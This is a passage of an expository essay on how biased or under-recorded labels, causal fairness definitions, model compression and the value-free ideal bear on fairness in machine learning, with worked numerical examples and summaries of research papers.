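The recording rate is the share of true cases that reach the files. For each group, the clinic knows only the recorded rate, which is the product of two unknowns, the true rate and the recording rate. Group B's recorded rate is 15%, so its true rate could be anything from 15% to 100%. Data from more patients would make the 15% more precise but would not narrow that range. False records would add a third unknown. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) describes a way to find groups that a system harms by collecting people's reports. Analysts can infer the true rate of harm from these reports only if they estimate or assume how often each group makes true and false reports.

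### Why more detail doesn't settle it

Adding inputs such as symptoms doesn't remove the problem. *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021) examines conditions such as intimate partner violence, where doctors diagnose only about 25% of true cases. A patient's chance of being diagnosed is the chance of having the condition, given their symptoms, multiplied by the share of true cases that doctors diagnose in the patient's group. Halving the first number for everyone and doubling the second leaves every patient's chance of being diagnosed unchanged, so the data can't show whether a condition is rare or under-reported.

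Shanmugam and Pierson proved that the *ratio* between two groups' true rates can still be recovered if we also assume that there are no false diagnoses, that doctors miss cases at random within each group, and that people with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the condition whatever their group. In the clinic, age can stand in for symptoms. Here are two ways group B's 150 diagnoses might divide by age.

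| Diagnosed | Group A | Group B, if younger | Group B, if the same age as A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60 | 240 of 400 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| Under 60 | 60 of 600 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 30 of 600 (5%) |

If group B is younger, patients of the same age have the same diagnosis rate in both groups. Under the assumptions, doctors are then equally thorough with both groups, and group B really has half as many cases. If the groups have the same ages, the assumptions imply that the true rates are equal and that doctors are half as likely to record a case when the patient is in group B. Neither pattern shows how many cases there are. The last column would also look the same if doctors missed nobody and group B had half the risk at every age. Shanmugam and Pierson offer checks that catch some false assumptions, but not a constant difference in risk like this one.

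Following the data over time may not help either. *Fundamental Lack of Information in Observed Disease and Hospitalization Data* (Mielke and Christiansen, 2023) proves for a standard family of epidemic models that even a constant level of under-reporting can stay hidden, although unreported cases also affect how fast the epidemic grows. The paper recommends testing donated blood for antibodies or testing a large random sample of people.

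Another approach is to look for cases where a trained model disagrees with its labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) does this for models that outline objects in images. It acknowledges that, without independently verified labels, a disagreement may come from model error or from harder images. The check also underestimates severe bias when the model has learned the faulty labels, because its outputs then agree with them.

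The clinic could answer its question by measuring the blood pressure of 200 randomly chosen patients from each group. If the records are complete, it should find about 60 cases in group A and 30 in group B. If doctors missed half of group B's cases, it should find about 60 in each group, and if they missed cases in both groups, about 75 in each.

### Testing a conclusion against what is missing

Courts can't sample crimes in this way, but researchers can calculate how much a conclusion depends on unrecorded crimes. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) did this for COMPAS in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. They asked whether the racial gaps in its error rates would disappear if White defendants reoffended as often as Black defendants but the police caught fewer of those who did. For simplicity, they assumed that the police caught every Black reoffender and arrested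 nobody wrongly.

The rates would be equal only if about 12% of the White defendants, or 295 people in ProPublica's data, had reoffended without being arrested. Nobody knows those people's scores, so the answer is a range.

| | White, as recorded | White, with 295 hidden reoffenders | Black, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 5% to 29% | 45% |
| Reoffenders given a low score | 48% | 37% to 60% | 28% |

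Both gaps remain no matter who the hidden reoffenders were. The usual explanation for the gaps was that the groups had different rearrest rates, but this calculation shows that equal reoffending rates would not be enough to remove them. The conclusion still depends on an assumption about how many hidden reoffenders there were.

### Two starting assumptions

When nobody can measure the true rates, a decision has to rest on some belief about them. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) identifies two common beliefs. The paper distinguishes the qualities someone wants to base a decision on, such as an applicant's perseverance, from the recorded data that stand in for them, such as a questionnaire score.

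"What you see is what you get" is the assumption that the records closely match people's real qualities. Friedler and colleagues proved that, if this is true, treating people with similar records similarly also means treating people with similar real qualities similarly. The clinic could then rank patients by the model's predictions. A strict cut-off would still break the rule of treating similar people similarly, because two nearly identical patients could fall on either side of it.

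"We're all equal" is the assumption that the groups are alike in the qualities that matter, so any large difference in the records comes from how people made the records. Friedler and colleagues proved that, under this assumption, giving the groups similar decisions overall avoids discrimination between them. The clinic could offer each group the same number of places in a treatment programme. The assumption rules out true counts of 300 and 150, but both groups could still have 300 cases, or both could have 375.

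Either assumption does harm when it is false. If the programme has 200 places, all for people with high blood pressure, a clinic that trusts its records would give 133 to group A and 67 to group B. If doctors had missed half of group B's cases, 44% of group A's patients with the condition would get a place, but only 22% of group B's. A clinic that assumes the groups are equal would give each 100 places. If the records were right, 33% of group A's patients with the condition would get a place, compared with 67% of group B's.

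Both assumptions can also be false at once, for example if group B had 200 cases and doctors recorded three quarters of them. Outside evidence can make one assumption more believable for a particular measurement. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, an American university entrance test, work differently for African American test-takers. This is a reason not to take a gap in those scores at face value.

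### When a fairness constraint improves accuracy

A fairness constraint usually makes a model fit its training data less well, but if the data are wrong, a worse fit can be an improvement. One such constraint, *equal opportunity*, requires a model to pick the same share of the recorded positive cases in each group. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) proved that this constraint can lead a learner trained on biased data to the most accurate model of the real world.

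For example, suppose each group at the clinic actually has 300 cases, and doctors recorded all of them in group A but only a random half in group B. The best possible rule picks 250 patients in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Picked by the best rule | 250 | 250 |
| Picked and recorded as ill | 225 | 112 |
| Not picked but recorded as ill | 75 | 38 |

In group B, the best rule picks 250 patients, 138 of whom look healthy in the files. The rule produces 176 apparent errors (138 + 38), while picking nobody produces only 150. An ordinary learner will therefore pick nobody in group B.

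Equal opportunity prevents this. The best rule satisfies the constraint because it picks 75% of the recorded cases in each group. Under this constraint, a model that picks nobody in group B must also pick nobody in group A, where its errors would rise from 100 to 300. The best rule therefore has fewer apparent errors overall (276 against 450), and the learner selects it.

The proof has strict conditions. The groups must have equal true rates, and the best rule must have the same error rate in both. Group A's records must be right, and the mislabelling in group B must be random. The data must also satisfy this inequality:

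(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)(1 − 2m) − e] > 0

Here r is group B's share of the population, e is the best rule's error rate, and m is the share of group B's positive cases that are mislabelled. In the example, r is 0.5, e is 0.1 and m is 0.5, which gives 0.35. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, the inequality holds for any amount of mislabelling short of 100%.

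Similar constraints can fail. *Equalised odds* also requires equal false positive rates, and the best rule appears to violate this because it picks 4% of group A's apparently healthy patients and 16% of group B's. Reweighting, the method Amsterdam used, works here if each recorded case in group B counts 2.43 times. Blum and Stangl show that it can fail if some of group B's negative cases are also missing from the data, since the overall proportions may then look normal. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the main result to other kinds of data and model, again provided the bias meets certain conditions.

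Equal opportunity corrects the data only if the groups are equal, and nobody can confirm this most important condition from the files. If the records were complete and group B really had 150 cases, the constraint would lead the learner to the same rule, but it would distort the data. The rule's 176 errors in group B would then be real, and picking nobody in that group would have been more accurate.

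Researchers can avoid this difficulty in experiments by starting with labels they treat as correct and corrupting some of them. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that changing positive labels to negative in a disadvantaged group sharply reduced the share of that group's positive cases that models found. With only a fifth of the labels changed, leaving the group out of the training data was better than including it. A developer with real records doesn't know what share of the labels is wrong, and so can't tell whether leaving a group out would be better.

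### Accurate records of an unjust world

Records can reflect social bias even when every entry is correct, as with the underpaid borrowers. Mitchell and colleagues add that even perfectly measured crime rates would also reflect social conditions and depend on what a society defines as a crime.

Suppose the clinic checks everyone and confirms that 30% of group A and 15% of group B have high blood pressure. It also learns that group A's rate is higher because the city built its airport next to their homes. If an insurer used these figures to charge group A more, its prices would be accurate, and group A would be paying for the city's decision. If the clinic used the same figures to give group A more treatment, few people would object.

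Someone might adopt the assumption that "we're all equal" without believing it. Friedler and colleagues allow for a college that knows its applicants' achievements differ by group but thinks the differences come from circumstances outside the applicants' control and shouldn't count. More data about achievement would not change the college's position, so its critics would have to argue about what admissions are for.

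### Imagining the same person in another group

Some researchers try to avoid comparing groups by asking what would have happened to one person. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) calls a decision fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. To check this, an analyst needs a causal model, a set of equations for how each fact about a person depends on other facts. The analyst infers the person's hidden characteristics from the data, changes the group in the equations, and recalculates everything that depends on it, including the prediction.

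In the paper's example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices using only the car's colour will overcharge people of that race. The price is unfair by this definition because, if their race were different, they would be less likely to drive a red car and would pay less. In a simple linear model, the insurer can fix this by adding race as an input, because the model can then adjust for the difference in colour preference.

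Kusner and colleagues also predicted the first-year grades of 21,790 American law students. The typical error was 0.873 with all the inputs, 0.894 without race and sex, and between 0.918 and 0.929 for models built to be counterfactually fair. These last models were slightly less accurate, and they are fair only if their causal equations are correct.

Suppose average grades are 3.4 in group A and 3.1 in group B, and a student from group B has 3.3. If being in group B lowers everyone's grade by 0.3, she would have had 3.6 in group A. But if she scored 0.2 above her group's average because of tutoring that only group B could get, she might have had 3.4 in group A. Both explanations can fit the recorded grades. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same data, and that even experiments on every variable would not generally settle which is right. They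 describe such models as conjectures that researchers should revise when new measurements contradict them.

Researchers later disagreed on this point. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argued that counterfactual fairness amounts to giving each group the same distribution of outcomes, which needs no causal model. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replied that for any model that gives groups the same distribution of outcomes, somebody could construct a causal account that fits the data and under which the model is unfair to individuals. Silva, who had worked on the original definition, seems right. The reply also means that nobody can certify counterfactual fairness from the data alone.

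### Can anyone change only a person's sex?

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raised a more basic objection. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley accepted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study. The gap disappeared within departments, because women more often applied to departments with fewer places per applicant. The standard causal analysis treats sex and choice of department as separate causes of admission, then estimates what would happen if an applicant's sex changed while the department stayed the same.

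This requires *modularity*, meaning that an analyst can change one part of the causal model without altering the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex as a social category isn't modular, because the expectation that men study mathematics is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society. In their comparison with Catholicism, belief in the Pope's authority is one of the beliefs and practices that make Catholicism the religion it is, rather than an effect of some separate Catholic property.

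They also imagine an admissions officer who dislikes attached earlobes. Rejecting people for their earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it would be the kind of discrimination that worries us only if society also treated people differently because of their earlobes, for instance by steering those with attached earlobes away from mathematics. If that is right, removing these social patterns to isolate the effect of the trait also removes what made the treatment discriminatory.

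The objection is strongest against tests that hold everything else fixed. Kusner and colleagues let the consequences of race, such as the colour of the car, change along with it. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) likewise concludes that other facts about a person should change too, because it accepts that race is a social construct. Somebody must still decide which facts those are. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the same point about choosing which worlds to imagine.

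One reply is that experiments need to change only a signal of race. In a well-known study, researchers sent employers matched résumés, and those with White-sounding names received 50% more calls for interview. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, argues that such tests are compatible with race being socially constructed, although deciding what counts as a signal of race involves social and moral questions. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, have since examined the related view that the effect of race is the effect of perceiving it. That view has to explain what an employer perceives, since a name may suggest a neighbourhood and a school as well as a race.

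*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) offers a different reply. It describes a bird trained to peck at anything red. Changing an object from red to blue always changes its exact shade too, say from crimson to cyan, but it still makes sense to say that the bird pecks because the object is red. "Red" and "crimson" describe the same color at different levels of detail. The paper likewise treats race as a summary of more detailed facts, which may include ancestry, appearance and social position. On this account, race causes worse treatment if changing those facts enough to change the person's race would change the treatment.

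This answers the claim that causal models can't represent race at all, but it doesn't determine which facts make up race. Mossé and colleagues accept that their method only makes such judgements explicit. Two analysts with the same data may therefore disagree about the employer who rejects applicants with career breaks. One who counts the expectation of caring for children as part of being a woman in our society will probably call this discrimination against women, while one who treats career breaks as a separate fact may not.

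### What exposed the bias in each case

The documented cases differ in what researchers had besides the records used for training.

| Case | Outside evidence |
|---|---|
| Faces and criminality | None, though new photographs taken under identical conditions could have supplied it |
| Health costs | Diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings |
| Kidney equation | Direct measurements of filtration with a tracer |
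| Drug arrests | A national survey of drug use |
| Medical school admissions | The same application scored again with a different sex and origin |
| Welfare applications | Only further judgements by city staff and experts |
| Word vectors | People's opinions on which word pairs were stereotypes |
| Language models | Matched texts that differed only in dialect or name |

For health costs, kidney function and drug arrests, researchers could estimate the true rate only because they had a second measurement of what the records were supposed to represent. Second measurements have gaps too, since people may hide drug use from a survey, and patients who rarely see a doctor have both lower costs and fewer diagnoses. A second measurement is most useful when its errors and the records' errors have different causes, which is why a blood test is better evidence of illness than another count of visits.

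Changing the name, dialect or recorded sex in an application or a text and running the model again shows directly whether the model responds to that detail, even when the true rate is unknown. This test doesn't show whether the training labels were wrong about anyone, and it would have missed the bias in the health-cost model, which didn't use race.

Amsterdam had the greatest difficulty because its check on the model used the same kind of judgement as its labels. The city could have fully investigated a random sample of applications, including ones that looked harmless. But if 3% of applications were fraudulent, the rate its Participation Council gave, 300 investigations would find only about nine cases, too few to compare groups. A much larger sample would mean many more intrusive checks.

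## Whether the learning step can be free of values

Even if the clinic has checked every patient, corrected its records, and settled what to predict and from which facts, it still has to choose a learning algorithm, decide how long to run it, and perhaps shrink the finished model to fit on a cheap device. Giles and Cliff Hooker thought that only one part of prediction, the step from inputs to output, could be free of interpretation. Engineers and philosophers disagree about whether that step can also be free of social and moral values.

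### The dispute over biased data

In June 2020 people began testing PULSE, a program that turns a pixelated face into a detailed one. It searches the realistic faces that a model called StyleGAN can generate for one that would match the pixelated picture if shrunk. Given a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a white man's face. Vice's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem* reported that photographs of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Lucy Liu came out as white women.

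Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the training photographs. "ML systems are biased when data is biased," he wrote in a tweet that The Gradient reproduces, adding that the same system would make everyone look African if trained on pictures from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, who led Google's work on ethical AI, objected that "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias" (tweet in the AI Incident Database). According to *Representing the Underrepresented*, LeCun thought people could fix biased datasets, while Gebru thought the bias came from social disparities that would remain even with a better dataset.

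VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias* gives LeCun some support, reporting that part of the dataset contained far more white men and women than Black women. But the artist Mario Klingemann got more varied faces from the same pixelated picture of Obama and the same StyleGAN model. According to a report from The Verge, also in the AI Incident Database, he changed only the search, which he started from several random points. The data therefore can't be the whole explanation, although they probably made white faces easier to find.

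Gebru's objection covered more than code. If the police used a program like PULSE to identify someone in blurred footage, it would invent a face, and an innocent person might resemble it. A perfectly balanced dataset wouldn't prevent that. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) also objects to the phrase "data is biased", because the phrase treats data as a fixed object and ignores the process that produced it.

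### How shrinking a model redistributes its errors

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in a 2021 article that developers can't remove bias by correcting data alone. FinRegLab's *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* summarises two of her reasons, that real data are messy and that developers can't fully anticipate which features will cause bias. *Bias in the Machine?* restates that developers would need to know in advance which sensitive attributes matter and have complete, reliable labels for them, but they rarely have that knowledge or those labels.

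She also argued that choices about the model itself affect how accurate it is for rare groups. One choice is how long to train, since a network usually learns common patterns first. Another is whether to use differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can influence the model. A pattern that appears in only a few records depends heavily on each of them, so this limit is more likely to keep the model from learning it.

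The most detailed evidence concerns compression, which makes a model small enough for a phone or other cheap device. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Sara Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues trained networks to decide whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. They then compressed the networks by *pruning*, which removes weights, and repeated the training many times to separate the effects of pruning from chance. Blond women made up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%.

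| | Full network | 95% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 94.7% | 93.4% |
| Men wrongly labelled blond | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Women wrongly labelled blond | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Blond men missed | 63% | 68% |
| Blond women missed | 19% | 27% |
| All errors, younger men | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| All errors, older men | 2.5% | 3.7% |

The researchers emphasise the false positive rate, which rose by 50% for men and 6% for women. The men's rate was tiny to begin with, so even a small absolute increase was large in percentage terms. The share of blond people whom the network missed rose more for women than for men, and the overall error rate rose by about a quarter for both sexes. The comparison by age is clearer. Among men, errors rose by 49% for the older group and 8% for the younger one, although the network's overall accuracy had fallen by little more than a percentage point.

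As a simplified example, suppose a network classifies 950 pictures of a common group and 50 of a rare one. One part of the network prevents 95 errors in the common group, another prevents 20 in the rare group, and the engineer has room for only one. The engineer keeps the first because that gives the higher overall accuracy. Overall accuracy then falls by two percentage points, but the rare group's error rate rises by 40.

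The method of compression matters too. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, reports that *quantization*, which stores each weight less precisely, affects particular classes of image much less than pruning does. In the blond hair experiment, storing weights in eight bits changed the networks' usual answer for about 410 images. Removing 70% of the weights, which saves slightly less space, changed it for 990. The two methods gave almost the same accuracy, 94.7% and 94.4%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to prefer either method.

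Pruning doesn't exaggerate every association. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) measured how far networks exaggerated the link between the label "chubby" and other labels for the same celebrity photographs. After pruning removed 99.5% of the weights, the figure rose from 1.9 to 8.6 for "big nose" but fell from 1.0 to 0.4 for "blond hair".

Rare groups probably fare worse because they are rare in the data, as LeCun could reply, but a developer using the same photographs can still make the problem better or worse.

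### Johnson's argument

These experiments show that a technical choice can have social effects. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson asks whether even a superhuman engineer, immune to self-interest, could build a value-free algorithm for making decisions about real people. She sets aside biased data and commercial pressure.

Her target is the *value-free ideal*. On this view, social values may guide which questions scientists study, but only values that aim at truth, such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity, should guide what they infer. Her argument adapts earlier work in feminist philosophy of science:

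1. Data underdetermine conclusions. Any finite set of data fits more than one conclusion about new cases, so an algorithm can't learn without further assumptions.
2. Nobody can cleanly divide these assumptions into truth-seeking ones and social ones, because choosing between them, or applying them in a particular society, brings in social values.
3. Any conclusion that goes beyond the data may be wrong, and deciding how much error to tolerate requires a moral judgement about the consequences.

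Few people dispute the first step, about inductive bias. For the second, Johnson draws on the philosopher Helen Longino. Scientists often prefer a new theory that agrees with accepted ones. But if the accepted theories leave out women, this preference helps keep women out, and a scientist who wants to change that has reason to prefer a theory that departs from them. Johnson argues that either preference then rests partly on social values.

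She also thinks a seemingly neutral virtue such as simplicity can take on the values of the society around it. Her example is the sleeping drug Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992. The researchers who ran the clinical trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism between men and women, so both got the same recommended dose. Twenty years later, researchers found that women were getting nearly twice as much as they should. Many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to make driving dangerous. In Johnson's view, the trial researchers had favoured simplicity by assuming one kind of patient, and they assumed a male one because their society treats men as the standard.

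Learning algorithms often favor simple formulas by adding a penalty for each extra number in the formula. Suppose a trial measures how much of a drug remains in the blood the next morning, and finds 20 units in each of 95 men and 40 in each of 5 women. A single average for everybody is 21, with a mean squared error of 19. Separate averages for men and women have no error but need one more number. If the penalty for that number is 25, the algorithm uses the single average and predicts 21 for a woman whose true level is 40. If the penalty is 10, it uses separate averages and predicts both groups correctly from the same data.

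This supports Johnson's claim that simplicity can do social harm, but it doesn't quite show that simplicity is a social value. A researcher who cared only about accuracy would also want to find the mistake, and testing several penalties on other patients might reveal it. But with so few women, the test could easily be inconclusive. Someone would then have to decide whether to recruit more women or accept the risk, and average accuracy would be little help in deciding.

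The third step goes back to the philosopher Richard Rudner, who wrote in 1953 that how sure we need to be "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". Johnson compares two uses of a program that recognises human shapes. An accuracy of 75% might be acceptable for switching on office lights, but a self-driving car needs near-perfect accuracy to avoid pedestrians.

Defenders of the value-free ideal reply that a model can report a probability and leave the decision to someone else. Suppose a default costs the bank $10,000 and a good loan earns it $1,000. The bank would then lend whenever the chance of default was below 9%. If it also counted $1,500 of harm to each good borrower it refused, the limit would rise to 20%. An applicant with a 15% chance of default would get the loan only in the second case, but the model's prediction would be the same in both.

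Johnson gives Rudner's response that reporting a probability already means accepting that the probability is right. She knows this is contested and grants the defenders' point for the sake of argument. But she argues that most programs in use go on to classify people or automate a decision, so few could count as value-free. The second step of her argument would also still apply to how the developers arrived at the probability. Her description of most programs is fair, but it leaves open whether the learning itself is neutral.

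She also points out that learning depends on assuming that the future will resemble the past. If the past was unjust, a model will reproduce the unjust pattern, and removing that pattern will make the model predict the present less well. Anyone who uses machine learning in such a society must therefore choose whether to carry the pattern forward.

This argument is convincing about models that make decisions, but less convincing about learning. The same prediction can add to an injustice or help relieve it, just as either an insurer or a clinic could use the blood pressure figures.

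### Sterkenburg's reply

In *Values in Machine Learning* (December 2025), Tom Sterkenburg says he thinks Johnson reaches her conclusion too quickly and overlooks the truth-related reasons engineers have for designing algorithms as they do. He doesn't defend value-free learning, however.

Sterkenburg begins by separating how a problem is formulated from how it is solved. Johnson treats the dispute over COMPAS, and the choice between calibration and equal error rates, as an example of choosing the assumptions that learning needs. Sterkenburg suggests that a fairness measure is instead part of the goal, as is the *loss function*, the formula that determines how bad each error is. Underdetermination becomes a problem only afterwards, when the algorithm has to generalise from past cases to new ones. The bank can decide for moral reasons that refusing a good borrower is a serious error, but it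 will still need a way to estimate the risk of an applicant unlike any in its table.

He then argues that some learning rules have a justification aimed at truth. The simplest is *empirical risk minimisation*, which takes a set of candidate formulas and picks the one with the fewest errors on the training data. For a finite set, a standard result gives this limit:

probability that any formula's training error differs from its true error by more than d ≤ 2N × e^(−2nd²)

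Here N is the number of candidate formulas, n is the number of training cases, and e is about 2.718. If no formula's training error differs from its true error by more than d, the chosen formula's true error is at most 2d above the best in the set. With the bank's 10,000 loans and d set at three percentage points, the probability that some formula's gap exceeds d is at most 0.00003 for 1,000 candidates and 0.03 for a million. For a billion, the limit is 30, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. This reason to prefer a small set of candidates doesn't depend on anyone's social values.

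The guarantee assumes that all the cases, old and new, are independent draws from the same source, and Sterkenburg acknowledges that theorists assume this partly because it is mathematically convenient. The classical theory also doesn't fully explain why very large modern networks predict as well as they do. And the guarantee covers only average error. If 50 of every 10,000 borrowers belong to a small group, a formula could be wrong about all of them and lose only half a percentage point of accuracy. Sterkenburg could say that someone chose the wrong goal. That seems right, but then his defence of the learning rule depends on a goal that people may have moral reasons to reject.

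A learning rule also needs assumptions about its subject, such as which formulas to consider. The philosopher Ravit Dotan argued from the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which prove that no algorithm learns well in every possible world. Since accuracy alone can't determine which assumptions to make, she thought social values were natural candidates for helping to choose them. Sterkenburg replies that knowledge of the subject can guide the choice. For example, a chemist who finds that one sample of a salt forms a certain kind of crystal can reasonably expect the same of other samples if the chemist assumes that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form, and makes that assumption because they think it is true.

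Someone could keep asking what justifies that belief, and what justifies the justification. David Hume argued in the 18th century that we can't justify our trust in past experience without relying on past experience. Johnson suggests that people must decide to stop asking at some point, and that this decision is practical and so depends on values. Sterkenburg answers that a missing justification doesn't by itself mean that social values are involved. If nothing can justify the assumption that the future will resemble the past, social values can't either. This seems to me the strongest part of his reply, because Johnson would need to argue separately that engineers actually make such a decision.

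### What the digit reader's designers chose

Sterkenburg's main example is a network that LeCun and colleagues designed in 1989 to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. It took small greyscale images and labelled each one from 0 to 9. The designers knew that a stroke that helps to identify a digit in one part of an image will probably help in another, and that a 7 is still a 7 if it moves slightly to the left. They therefore built a *convolutional network*, which looks for the same features everywhere in the image. This reduced the number of weights to learn, so the designers expected the network to generalise better.

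But accuracy did not determine all their choices. They wanted few mistakes, but the usual training method can't work directly with a count of mistakes, because small changes to the weights usually leave the count unchanged. They minimised the squared error instead, which can be lower even when there are more mistakes. Suppose a network should output 1 for each of three images, and anything above 0.5 counts as correct. Outputs of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 are all correct, with a total squared error of 0.48. Outputs of 1, 1 and 0.4 include one mistake, but their total squared error is only 0.36.

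Sterkenburg concedes that such practical judgements are inevitable, but leaves open whether they count as values in Johnson's sense, since computational convenience is not obviously a social or ethical matter. He also concedes that truth was never the only consideration in deciding to automate postcode reading, or in deciding that mail passing through Buffalo, New York, was representative enough to train on. He admits that his boundary between formulating a problem and solving it is hard to maintain in practice. Squared error, for example, is part of the goal, but the designers chose it to suit the training method. If choices at different stages affect one another in this way, social considerations may well influence the design of the algorithm too.

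Part of the disagreement depends on what "value-laden" means. Sterkenburg borrows the philosopher Zina Ward's distinction between the causes and effects of a choice and the reasons for it. Almost any technical choice has social causes or effects, so he thinks it trivial to call algorithms value-laden in that sense. He asks instead whether values provide the reasons. Sara Hooker and colleagues showed that pruning affects some groups more than others, but not that anyone prunes for social reasons, so their finding alone doesn't make pruning value-laden by this standard. Once developers know about the effect, however, saving memory no longer fully justifies pruning, because they have to decide whether the saving is worth the extra errors and who should bear them.

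Sterkenburg doesn't try to answer the third step of Johnson's argument, which he says philosophers generally consider the strongest. His reply therefore weakens her claim that truth-seeking and social reasons can't be separated, but she still has a good case that someone must make a moral judgement before accepting a model.

### Whether learning needs a theory

There is a similar dispute about whether learning can be free of theory. Mel Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, compares the value-free ideal with the theory-free ideal, which Andrews and colleagues also blamed for the face studies. Andrews takes no position on values, but argues that learning without theory is impossible because learning requires both an inductive bias and a concept of what makes the examples instances of the same thing.

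Andrews disagrees with several philosophers who think machine learning is theory-free in some important sense. Srećković, Berber and Filipović argue that its models come from data instead of theoretical assumptions about what they describe, so they can predict without explaining. Florian Boge contrasts computer simulation, which starts from a conception of the thing under study, with deep learning, which starts from a conception of the data. All four expect the difference to change science. Mieke Boon agrees that the learning process needs no theory or law as input, but concludes from this that machine learning can't replace science.

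Two cases support Andrews's view that the ideal is harmful as well as mistaken. The first is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. Its developers relied on the fact that amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to vary together across related proteins, and they penalised shapes that broke known rules about chemical bonds. AlphaFold 2 became one of machine learning's greatest successes in science.

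The other case is a method for studying which genes are active in individual cells. It compresses thousands of measurements per cell into a two-dimensional plot, where researchers look for meaningful groups of cells. Its supporters valued it for needing little human input. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested part of the method on a known shape, and the plot obscured the shape and showed groups that did not exist. These cases are good evidence that theory can help and that ignoring it can mislead researchers, but two cases are too few to show that every successful model needs theory.

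In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* (2025), Termine, Ratti and Facchini deny that every machine learning model is theory-laden. They use "theory" to mean *domain-theory*, the models, laws, concepts and background assumptions of the science that uses the model, and not the mathematics of learning. They agree that scientists need domain-theory to use a model, but argue that engineers can usually build one without it.

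Termine and colleagues compare machine learning with a standard model of epidemics, which divides people into those who can catch a disease, those who have it, and those who have recovered or died. Writing the model's equations requires some idea of how infection spreads. But an engineer could take an image network that detects signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans and retrain it to detect arthritis in knees without knowing anything about knees. The new images would need a similar format, and the engineer might adjust some settings. They call such work *theory-indifferent*. They accept that AlphaFold's developers used biology, but regard using such knowledge as optional.

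Theory can still get into the model through the data, because biologists or doctors chose what to record and how to classify it. Termine and colleagues call this *theory-infection*, and they don't count it as part of building the model because it happens beforehand.

| | What "theory" means | Does building a model require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Srećković, Berber and Filipović | Assumptions about the mechanism behind the data | No |
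| Andrews | Any knowledge or conception of what the data describe | Yes, starting with the formulation of the problem |
| Termine and colleagues | Knowledge from the science that will use the model | Usually not, once the data exist |

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of machine learning. Andrews includes the choice of problem and the collection of data, while Termine and colleagues count only the steps that come after both. Andrews puts Boon among those who think machine learning is theory-free, while Termine and colleagues put her among those who think theory is inevitable. Both readings have a basis, since Boon thinks the learning process needs no theory but the research around it does.

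They also disagree about what philosophers should ask next. Termine and colleagues complain that Andrews moves between saying that machine learning should use theory and saying that it must. If theory is optional, the useful question is when it makes models better, for example by helping them work under new conditions. They measure success by accuracy on new data from the same source as the training data. The network that sorted police photographs from company portraits also succeeded by that standard. Its builders did not need a sound theory of crime, but deciding whether the network had detected criminality required one.

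Building a model may still involve values even if Termine and colleagues are right about how engineers do it. The engineer who retrained the network for knees could prune it to run on a clinic's cheapest computer, still without knowing anything about arthritis. If the training scans included few older women, the smaller network might miss their arthritis more often, and the clinic would have to decide whether a cheaper computer justified the missed cases.
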